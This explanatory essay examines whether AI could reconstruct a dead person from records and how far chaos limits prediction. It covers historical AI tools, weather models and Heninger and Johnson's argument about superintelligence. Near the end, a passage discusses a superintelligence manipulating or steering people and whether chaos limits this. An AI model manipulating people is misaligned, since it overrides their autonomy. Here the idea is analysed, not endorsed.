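Ray Kurzweil's father, Fredric, was a conductor who fled Vienna in 1938 and died of a heart attack in 1970. Kurzweil kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers, and wants to use them to bring him back. He explained the plan to Kushner (2009) in *When Humans & Machines Merge*. An AI would send nanobots into the grave to collect DNA, and into the brains of Kurzweil and anyone else who remembers Fredric to read their memories of him. It would then combine the DNA and memories with the papers. Kurzweil expects exponential growth in computing to make this possible.

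He accepts that the result might not be his father in a philosophical sense. But according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also claims that it would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive. Presumably he means that another half-century of life would have changed the real Fredric. The standard of success is then how closely the copy resembles the man his son remembers.

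A much simpler version already exists. From 2016, Kurzweil and his daughter Amy, a cartoonist, digitized thousands of Fredric's documents and built a chatbot from them. It answers typed questions with lines Fredric wrote, according to NPR's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* (2023). The family has found no recording of his voice. Kurzweil calls the chatbot "the first step in bringing my father back", The New York Times (2024) reports. But he has also said that using it was only "a little bit like talking to him", in an interview relayed by PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*.

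This chatbot answers only in Fredric's own words, but it can use them in the wrong context. In *Chatbots of the dead*, Amy Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Story point out that people write cover letters in a different voice from family letters. The chatbot could answer a question from his granddaughter with a sentence he wrote to impress an employer.

### Why the records might be enough

Records that each reveal little can settle a question when combined. Suppose 4,000 people could have written an unsigned letter, and each clue in it fits one person in 50 by chance. If the clues are independent, the first leaves about 80 wrong candidates, the second leaves one or two, and the third probably leaves none. A machine might be able to compare every clue with every archive, which a historian rarely has time to do.

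Machines can now read much of the handwriting that slows this work. The Canadian historian Mark Humphries tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 pages of English from the 18th and 19th centuries, written in dozens of different hands. It got 4.89% of the words wrong, not counting errors in punctuation or capitalization. One of his projects grew out of a plan to digitize 10 million pages of First World War records, which would take one person about 400 working years to read at five minutes a page.

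A document's own contents can also help correct errors in its transcription. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes giving a newer OpenAI model 353 images of a merchant's account book and a transcription with 8,002 rows. The model used the sums in the book to find mistakes, since a misread price makes the total wrong.

Prior knowledge of a language can be enough to break a cipher. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, so finding the right one takes about 88 bits of information. English is so repetitive that each letter of the scrambled message supplies about 3.2 bits, because most keys turn it into nonsense. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to calculate the length at which only one sensible reading is likely to remain. For this cipher it is 88/3.2, or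 about 28 letters. AI systems have had success with harder historical ciphers. UNIAN's *Нейромережа GPT-6.2 Astra за 22 хвилини розгадала історичну таємницю 200-річної давнини* mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra broke a 217-year-old cipher of Napoleon's in six hours, and that Claude Fable 5.1 broke one in 44 minutes that had resisted for 373 years.

Human lives also have a lot of regularity. A model that knew the music, schools and politics of 1930s Vienna could fill in much of a Jewish conductor's life there from a few dates. But each day of a life brings new events that earlier letters may not reveal, whereas the cipher has one key, and all additional ciphertext helps to find it.

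### Fifty boxes and one brain

A standard storage box holds about 2,500 sheets of paper. If every sheet in the 50 boxes carried 2,000 characters of typed text, the boxes would hold 250 million characters. Ordinary English contains roughly one bit of information per character once a good model has removed the predictable part, so the total would be about 2.5 × 10^8 bits. This is an overestimate, because some of the papers are bills and sheet music.

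Estimates of how much information a brain stores differ by a factor of about 500,000. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used tests of how much people remember from reading and looking at pictures to estimate that a person accumulates about 10^9 bits of memory over a lifetime. In 2015 Tom Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues measured connections between neurons in a rat's brain and found about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for each connection to store 4.7 bits. If a human brain has 100 trillion such connections, the figure Kurzweil uses, it could hold about 5 × 10^14 bits.

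| Source | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Fredric's differences from a standard human genome | 3 × 10^7 |
| 50 boxes full of typed text | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| Lifetime memory, from Landauer's tests | 10^9 |
| Capacity of the brain's connections | 5 × 10^14 |

The boxes therefore hold at most a quarter of the lower estimate for the brain and about one two-millionth of the higher one. The DNA adds little, and it describes what Fredric inherited, not what happened to him. Identical twins have almost the same DNA and still become different people with different memories.

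If the lower estimate is right and every bit in the boxes records a fact about Fredric's memory, 750 million bits would remain unknown, and 2^750,000,000 different sets of memories would fit the same papers. A strong prior makes most of these sets very improbable. If nine tenths of his memory was what any Viennese musician of his age would have known, only about 100 million bits were particular to him, which is less than the boxes could hold.

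On that assumption, the quantity of information no longer rules out the plan, but most of the information is about the wrong things. Ten thousand bills won't reveal what Fredric thought on the boat to America if he never wrote it down. If he regretted leaving Vienna but told no one, a Fredric without that regret would have left the same 50 boxes, so only the prior could make one version more probable than the other.

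The prior describes what was typical of people like Fredric, and it may be wrong about him. NPR reports that Brahms was his favorite composer, which would have been a decent guess for a Viennese conductor. It also reports that he was quite shy except when he performed. A model might well have guessed that a man who spent his career in front of choirs and orchestras was outgoing, and nobody would notice the mistake without his family's account.

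In a story in Communications of the ACM, the narrator builds an avatar of a dead relative from letters and home movies. He has no recording of the man's voice, so he averages the voices of Theodore Roosevelt and a cousin, which match his dim memory of it. The resulting voice may be convincing, but it comes from two other people.

### Information that survives out of reach

Someone might answer that nothing is ever really lost. In the known laws of physics, two different states of an isolated system never evolve into exactly the same state. Laplace's intelligence could therefore work back from the present to 1970, or to the closed room of 1750. (Physicists still disagree about whether quantum measurement is an exception.)

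The sound of that conversation faded within about a second, as the walls and air turned its energy into heat. A room of 50 cubic meters contains about 10^27 molecules of air. Storing even one bit about each would take thousands of times the world's digital storage, and one bit is far too little, because collisions quickly magnify any error in a molecule's position. Those molecules have since mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. Some of the heat also left the Earth as infrared light, which may now be more than 270 light-years away. No machine can overtake that light, so part of the data will always be missing, however intelligent the machine is.

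Something similar happened to Fredric's memories. They depended on the arrangement of connections in one brain, which decay scattered after he died. His DNA had a much better chance of surviving because his body made trillions of copies of it, some inside hard bone and teeth.

In practice, reconstructing a past event depends on whether something made a compact, durable record of it before the information spread out. In 1860 the French inventor Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville sang into a device that traced sound waves on soot-covered paper. He never meant the tracing to be played back, and nobody did so until 2008, when researchers scanned it and turned it into sound. At first they played it at twice the correct speed and thought they were hearing a girl. Scott had recorded a tuning fork beside his voice, and once the researchers read its frequency correctly, the singer turned out to be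 a man, probably Scott.

A superintelligence might find many more recordings of this kind in places nobody has thought to look, but it couldn't recover the songs Scott sang without recording them.

### Damaged inscriptions and burnt scrolls

Researchers can test methods for restoring damaged texts by hiding letters they already know. Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues did this with Aeneas, a Google DeepMind program they described in *Nature* in 2025. They trained it on about 176,000 Latin inscriptions. For gaps of up to ten characters, the correct restoration was among its first 20 suggestions 73% of the time. The rate fell to 58% when the length of the gap was unknown.

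Even with 20 guesses, Aeneas missed more than a quarter of the easier gaps. Roman inscriptions are full of stock phrases, which a program can often complete from a few letters. A missing personal name is harder to restore unless it occurs elsewhere, and it may be the only thing a historian wants.

Aeneas also identified the correct Roman province, out of 62, for 72% of inscriptions and dated inscriptions to within about 13 years of historians' estimates. For the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own deeds, it gave two likely periods rather than a single date. One was in the last decade BC and the other, more probable, was between AD 10 and 20, which match the two sides of a scholarly dispute over the text's date.

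Ithaca, an earlier program for Greek inscriptions, made historians much more accurate in a 2022 test. Historians working alone restored hidden text correctly 25% of the time. Ithaca alone was correct 62% of the time, and historians using it were correct 72% of the time.

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal that fall apart when unrolled. Researchers instead scan the scrolls with powerful X-rays, trace the rolled layers on a computer and train a neural network to detect ink. In the Vesuvius Challenge, a public competition, three students won $700,000 in early 2024 for revealing more than 2,000 characters of one scroll, about 5% of its text.

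Their network examined tiny patches of papyrus and contained no model of Greek. Because it couldn't generate plausible sentences, readable Greek was good evidence that the ink was real, even though the network could misclassify a crack as ink. Other contestants found much of the same text with their own programs. In 2025 two groups separately read the title of another scroll, *On Vices*, by the philosopher Philodemus.

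Aeneas estimates what wording usually stood in a gap. A better language model would improve those estimates, but it could not choose between wordings that are equally likely. The ink detector measures the ink itself, so it can recover a sentence that nobody would have guessed, but only if the ink survives.

### Identifying an anonymous author

Identifying who wrote a text is easiest when there are few candidates. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College trained a separate small language model on each of eight authors' books, then measured how well each model predicted text it hadn't seen. A model trained on one author predicted that author's other writing best. The researchers applied the method to the fifteenth Oz book, which the publisher had issued under L. Frank Baum's name after his death. The results indicated that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote it, as scholars already believed.

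A comparison limited to Baum and Thompson will pick the closer match even if a third person wrote the book. *Handcrafted Feature–Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings* (2026) addresses this problem for sketches, where researchers can rarely list every possible artist. Its method trains a separate model for each artist to accept or reject a drawing, so it doesn't have to choose the closest artist on a list.

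What people write about can identify them better than their writing style does. Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models could link pseudonymous internet accounts to real people or to their other accounts, partly by combining details such as jobs, places and interests. When 90% of the identifications had to be correct, the system identified up to 68% of the users, while the best older method identified almost none. The researchers knew the correct matches in advance, so they could measure the error rates. But their subjects had left long online records, which do not exist for people who lived in 1808.

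### Predicting a person's answers

The nearest thing to a test of Kurzweil's plan is to model living people, because a researcher can check the model's answers against the person's own. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere did this in 2024 with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for two hours, and a language model given the transcript then predicted that person's answers to a long social survey.

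The predictions matched about 69% of the answers. When people repeated the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers only about 81% of the time, so the models did 85% as well as the people did. Models given only facts such as age, sex and political views did 71% as well. Most of the accuracy therefore came from information about what similar people think, and two hours of conversation added the rest.

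In a harder test in 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University ran 19 new studies comparing people with AI "digital twins" built from each person's answers to hundreds of questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between twin and human averaged about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers were also less varied than the humans', as you would expect from models that tend to give typical answers. The detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another but did little to improve predictions of each person's exact answers.

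Better models will probably raise these figures. Fredric is a harder subject, though, because nobody can interview him, and his papers cover only what he wrote and kept.

### The artist of an 1808 sketchbook

In November 2026 Humphries reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had identified the artist of an anonymous sketchbook at Yale's Beinecke Library. The book has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolors, and records a journey from Montreal to Lake Superior and back in 1808. Only three of the pictures are dated. Hundreds of boats and canoes made the trip every year, so thousands of people could have drawn the pictures. Humphries had spent many hours trying to identify the artist without success.

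According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*, he gave the model the images and a couple of his own suggestions, which turned out to be false leads. After 22 minutes it named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, the vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat serving as a British officer. Centrum.cz's *Historici pátrali roky, ChatGPT měl jasno za 22 minut. Rozhodl jediný zápis* describes one link between Chabot and the sketchbook. The merchant Joseph Frobisher noted that Chabot left Lachine, near Montreal, on 6 June 1808, and the sketchbook has a view of Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa, dated 8 June.

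The model also found a footnote in a 2014 dissertation about refugees from the French Revolution that mentioned a diary Chabot kept on his travels. At the model's suggestion, Humphries ordered the microfilm from Cleveland State University to test the idea. The diary's handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook, and the route and dates matched too. On 18 June, at Fort St. Joseph, Chabot wrote that he had taken a sketch, and he described the view of the fort that appears in the book.

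This is strong evidence, mainly because the model named Chabot and the diary before Humphries had read a page of it. If the diary had placed Chabot in Quebec that June, the idea would have failed. The route and dates are weaker evidence than they look, since a companion in the same canoe could have drawn the same views on the same days. The handwriting and Chabot's own mention of the sketch count against a companion having drawn them. However, Humphries compared the handwriting himself, already knowing which name he hoped to confirm. An independent expert could test this better by comparing the captions with samples from several travelers, without knowing which was Chabot's.

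*GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026) notes that Yale's catalogue still lists the artist as unknown and that nobody has published an independent review. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the same artist in about 35 minutes but missed the diary. Without the diary, Humphries would have had a good suggestion but no easy way to check it. The attribution to Chabot is very probably correct, but it is not yet official.

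One success isn't enough to estimate how often the model is wrong. On some other questions of authorship, it gave Humphries only cautious guesses, according to 24tv.ua's *Новейшая модель OpenAI за 20 минут нашла автора загадочного альбома 1808 года*. He doesn't think such models are ready for deep historical interpretation. The discovery also didn't require superintelligence. A French historian already knew about the diary, and historians of the fur trade knew about journeys like this one, but they had little reason to read each other's work.

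### How anyone could check a copy of Fredric

Chabot's diary could have proved the model wrong. A copy of Fredric needs a similar test, but at present the main judge is his son, Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil told NPR that the chatbot's answers were similar to what he remembered his father would have said. That is a reasonable, but informal, check on a program built only from Fredric's papers. In the full plan, however, nanobots would also copy Kurzweil's memories into the reconstruction, so if he found it convincing, that might only mean that his memories had been copied accurately.

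Memories can also be wrong. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall as children, along with true stories from relatives. Six came to remember the false event, at least in part. Relatives who have told one another the same story for fifty years are not independent witnesses.

Kurzweil could run a fairer test by sealing ten of the boxes, building the copy from the other 40, and asking it what Fredric wrote in the letters he had sealed away. He should put the same questions to a second program, given only the fact that the writer was a Viennese conductor in New York. If the copy did no better than the second program, it would have captured very little of Fredric himself. If it did much better, Kurzweil could reasonably trust it on the kinds of things his father wrote about, but not on a regret that Fredric kept to himself.

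Papers held outside the family would be even more useful. In 1938 Fredric wrote to Gertrude Ely, the American philanthropist who then sponsored his visa. If that letter turned up in someone else's archive and the family had no copy, Kurzweil could ask the reconstruction what was in the letter before anyone opened it.

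## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Reconstructions of the past often fail because the evidence has disappeared, but forecasts can fail even with excellent measurements, because small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson argue that this would limit even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics.

Heninger and Johnson argue that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future only for a short time. They accept, for the sake of argument, that Laplace's intelligence, which knows the present exactly, could calculate the future exactly. But every real instrument gives a finite number of digits, computers round their results, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise. Better engineering can reduce some of these errors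 but cannot remove them all.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a measurement is wrong by a small amount d. In a chaotic system, the error after time t is roughly

d × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size D. Setting d × e^(λt) equal to D and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = ln(D/d)/λ

Better instruments reduce the initial error d, but the prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of d, so measuring k times as precisely adds only ln(k)/λ to the horizon. If a tenfold improvement adds three days, a hundredfold improvement adds six and a thousandfold adds nine. A better algorithm can sometimes avoid an exponentially long search, but it cannot change λ, which is a property of the system being predicted.

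A chaotic system can be predictable for a long time if λ is small. The Solar System is chaotic, but an error in a planet's position takes about ten million years to grow tenfold. The astronomer Jacques Laskar estimated that an error of 15 meters in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 meters after ten million years and 150 million kilometers after a hundred million. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses centuries ahead but not the Earth's position on its orbit in a hundred million years.

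### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) applies the argument to a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimeters, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 centimeters between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

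L × 2d/R = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An atom is about 10^(−10) meters wide, and 5^12 is about 244 million, so after 12 bounces an error the width of an atom reaches 2.4 centimeters, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one path hits the middle of the next disk, the other misses it. Aiming a million times more precisely would delay this by ln(10^6)/ln 5 bounces, or about 8.6.

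Heninger is wrong to say that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing an object as heavy as a pinball more precisely than the width of an atom. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be fixed, but a heavy ball's speed can be very precise even when its momentum is slightly uncertain. For an 80-gram ball moving at one meter per second, the best compromise between the two leaves an error of about 6 × 10^(−18) meters when the ball reaches the next disk, which is about 17 million times smaller than an atom. The LIGO observatories, which detect gravitational waves, already measure movements smaller than this in 40-kilogram mirrors.

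The correction hardly helps the player, though. Starting from an error 17 million times smaller raises the limit from 12 bounces to about 22. At room temperature, random thermal motion would also shift the ball by about a tenth of an atom's width between disks, which brings the limit back to about 13. Heninger's figure was wrong in principle by a factor of millions, but his conclusion still holds because the limit depends only on the logarithm of that figure.

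Describing the ball as a quantum wave doesn't let us predict its path any further ahead either. Heninger argues that the wave spreads at the same rate as the ordinary error, so after about a dozen bounces the calculation gives the ball some chance of being almost anywhere on the table.

### Weather beyond two weeks

Meteorologists estimate how fast errors grow in the atmosphere by running simulations, because no one can derive it from two lengths. The usual figure for the limit of weather prediction is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later estimates are a little longer. One puts the limit outside the tropics at about 15 days if starting errors fell to a tenth of their present size.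 More detailed simulations give 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them, and averages over many forecasts may have some skill for 23 days.

Errors double about once a day in GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. The table uses that rate to compare the weather with Heninger's pinball.

| Improvement in measurement | Extra bounces of the pinball | Extra days of forecast |
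|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 8.6 | 20 |
| 1 billion times | 12.9 | 30 |

Suppose forecast errors double every day and a forecaster can predict the weather ten days ahead. To predict whether it will rain on one town in three months, the forecaster would need measurements about 10^24 times as precise. Wind speed has no meaning at that precision, because air consists of molecules flying in all directions at hundreds of meters per second.

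The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the table implies, because very small errors seem to grow faster than large ones. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how this happens in physics-based simulations. A tiny disturbance grows fastest inside storm clouds and completely changes the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread through waves in the air and, after about two weeks, alter even the largest weather systems.

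If smaller errors grow faster, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. If one tenfold improvement added four days, the next two, the next one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days, however good the instruments became. Meteorologists often reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this absolute limit and use "chaos" for the ordinary error growth in the formula.

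Forecasters haven't reached that limit yet. Selz and Craig report an earlier estimate that the butterfly effect will dominate only when errors in a forecast's starting conditions fall to about a tenth of today's. Until then, better measurements should continue to lengthen forecasts, and a superintelligence that designed better satellites could extend them by several days.

In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures with a tiny fraction of the computing power, although they struggle with unprecedented extremes. A model the team trained gave useful forecasts for about nine days.

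The AI models learned from about 40 years of weather records. An earlier calculation had suggested that forecasting from data alone would take about 10^30 years of records, partly because it assumed that a forecaster would have to find a past day almost identical to today. Neural networks don't need such a match. The limit applied to forecasting by matching past days, though people could easily have mistaken it for a limit on prediction in general.

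### The 30-day experiment

Vonich and Hakim tested whether the two-week limit is real by searching for better starting conditions. They ran GraphCast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere on a given date and compared the forecast with the actual weather. The program then calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, and they repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. The final changes were about as large as the usual errors in such estimates, so the real atmosphere could plausibly have been in the adjusted state.

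They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The average mean square error at ten days fell by 86%, and the worst case improved by 77%. In a set of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. They concluded that a forecast can succeed far beyond two weeks from some starting conditions.

The method requires data on the very weather it is predicting, so this was not a 30-day forecast in the ordinary sense. The changes also reduced error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Much of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

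The same researchers have since weakened their claim. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim kept the starting conditions unchanged and made small adjustments to GraphCast itself for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted the starting conditions. Since the two methods work about equally well, a good fit doesn't show whether the original forecast failed because of bad measurements or a bad model.

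They then adjusted both together, but kept a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. On a standard measure of pressure patterns, the changed starting conditions alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, down from 79%, while the reduction for Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. This suggests that some of the correction is real. But allowing a separate adjustment to GraphCast for each day reduced its error by 87%, and Vonich and Hakim suspect that such a flexible method may simply be fitting the known outcome. They now doubt that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

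In a fairer test, researchers would calculate the corrections from past weather only, apply them to today's measurements, and check the forecast a month later. Nobody has yet shown that this gives a useful 30-day forecast.

### The missing butterfly

AI models have another weakness as evidence about how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Selz and Craig gave six of them starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models the differences grew slowly, as if better measurements could extend forecasts forever. In others they grew quickly, but only because of numerical noise, and in some cases the result depended on which kind of processor ran the model.

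Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts don't fully solve the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them from one starting date in June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from small weather patterns to large ones, as they should, but the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors.

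The models do get some kinds of error growth right. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes an AI model that found the disturbances that most quickly spoil forecasts of tropical cyclones. Those disturbances also grew rapidly in a physics-based model.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI models forecast well partly because they lack the butterfly effect. The training data leave out small, fast processes such as individual clouds, so the models learn their average effect without simulating the errors that grow in them. The team tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. When the training data included everything, errors grew rapidly, and forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse.

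They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect, while the one-hour version's showed something like it and were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less controlled than the one in the toy atmosphere, because the one-hour version feeds its own output back in 24 times as often, which alone could add errors.

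The same team trained models to infer earlier weather from the present state. The models' reconstructions remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for forecasts, whereas Laplace's intelligence would know the past and the future equally well.

If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, an AI model can forecast well and still be unreliable for estimating how far ahead forecasting is possible. Physics-based simulations still give the best estimate of that limit, roughly two to three weeks for the weather on a particular day. But the simulations are imperfect, so this estimate is much less certain than the geometry of the pinball table.

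### Chaos in neurons and people

Heninger and Johnson are most interested in predicting people. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons in living sense organs can all behave chaotically, but do not always do so. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether an atom-sized disturbance can grow until it changes what someone does. If a decision depends on the combined activity of thousands of neurons, the disturbance might average out before it affected the decision.

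Their larger claims are conjecture, and they present them as such. They think it "likely" that chaos makes some important parts of human behavior inherently unpredictable, and "plausible" that some things people do require the amplification of atomic-scale uncertainty.

People are not perfectly consistent, and participants in the Stanford survey study changed some of their answers within two weeks. Chaos in the brain could explain some of these changes, but so could boredom, guessing or something they read in the meantime.

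Heninger and Johnson argue that if human behavior is partly unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, and especially to keep precise control of someone for a long time. A reader on the LessWrong forum objected that people are already easy to manipulate, and that plenty of ordinary humans are good at it. A swindler who writes to a million people can succeed if one in a thousand sends money, without predicting what any one of them will do. Another reader thought that chaos might still offer some protection, because the influence could fade when contact stopped, and a retreat in the countryside might be enough to end it. Nobody has tested this, and cults and addictions suggest that some influences last well after contact ends.

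Heninger and Johnson also think chaos could make it far harder, or even impossible, to copy a brain on an ordinary computer. A practical copy would replace each neuron with a simple model. If a neuron amplifies tiny differences inside itself, the simple model may go wrong, and the programmer would then have to simulate the neuron's proteins or even its atoms.

This objection is strong if a copy has to do exactly what the original would have done next Tuesday, but much weaker if it only has to think as well as the original. The original might also have acted differently on Tuesday if a few molecules had started the day in different places, and would still be the same person. Another reader pointed out that brains reliably do very unlikely things, such as getting people to the Moon, so they must use methods that pick up regularities in the world. Chaos cannot supply those methods. The reader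 also argued that if a brain does need some randomness, a program can get it from a random-number generator.

### Getting results without exact predictions

Long-run statistics may be predictable even when single events are not. Nobody can predict in January whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July, but July will predictably be warmer. Similarly, a superintelligence could not predict where one pinball will be after 20 bounces, but it could probably predict how many of a million balls would still be among the disks. Heninger and Johnson accept that such statistics can be predicted for simple chaotic systems, and think a superintelligence might predict them better than people do.

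They add that the statistics can also be unpredictable. In some systems the averages drift chaotically, so fifty years of records are a poor guide to the next fifty. Other systems can settle into very different patterns depending on how they start. Even then, some regularities may remain, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small swirls, and a clever enough mind might find others.

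Someone who can act on a chaotic system can correct its course. Suppose a camera measures the pinball's path to within a tenth of a millimeter. Without corrections, that error grows past the radius of a disk by the fourth bounce. If the machine can nudge the ball after every bounce, the error grows only to about half a millimeter before the next nudge removes most of it, and the ball can keep bouncing as long as the machine works. The nudges can be small because small changes have large effects in a chaotic system. Between 1982 and 1985, NASA used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft to a comet with small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon.

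Control of this kind still requires prediction, but only as far as the next correction. It also requires continual measurement and enough influence in the right places. Those conditions are easy to meet on a pinball table. Meeting them in the atmosphere would take an enormous number of sensors and some way to push the air, and an uncorrected error would soon start growing again. People can also resist being steered. One LessWrong reader noted that people could base their decisions on good random numbers, making them hard to influence with a few small pushes.

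A planner can often avoid the chaotic part of a problem. Heninger observes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the disks whenever they can. They catch it with a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. A farmer who doesn't know when it will rain can build a reservoir. One reader suggested asking a superintelligence to plan as sensible people already do, without relying on predictions of unpredictable things.

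Avoiding chaos can be expensive. A reservoir, for example, takes a lot of money to build, and a perfect forecast would make it unnecessary. Some goals also depend on chaotic events that planning cannot avoid. A company that has to hold an outdoor ceremony on a particular day next spring can hire a tent, but it cannot ensure dry weather.

Heninger and Johnson show that no physical mind can be Laplace's intelligence, because its measurements would never be exact. A superintelligence could still be much better than people, and they say that many tasks can be done far better than humans do them. People have built cities and cured diseases in the same chaotic world, so intelligence can be quite useful despite chaos. One reader imagined an AI equal to ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. It could not forecast the weather three months ahead, but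 it would far exceed humanity at anything that depends on science, engineering or organization.

A small lead in prediction can decide even a chaotic contest. Heninger allows that a superintelligence using sharper cameras and more precisely made parts might predict the pinball's motion after eight bounces better than people can. Against opponents who could predict only three bounces ahead, it would win most bets without having to predict the thirteenth bounce.
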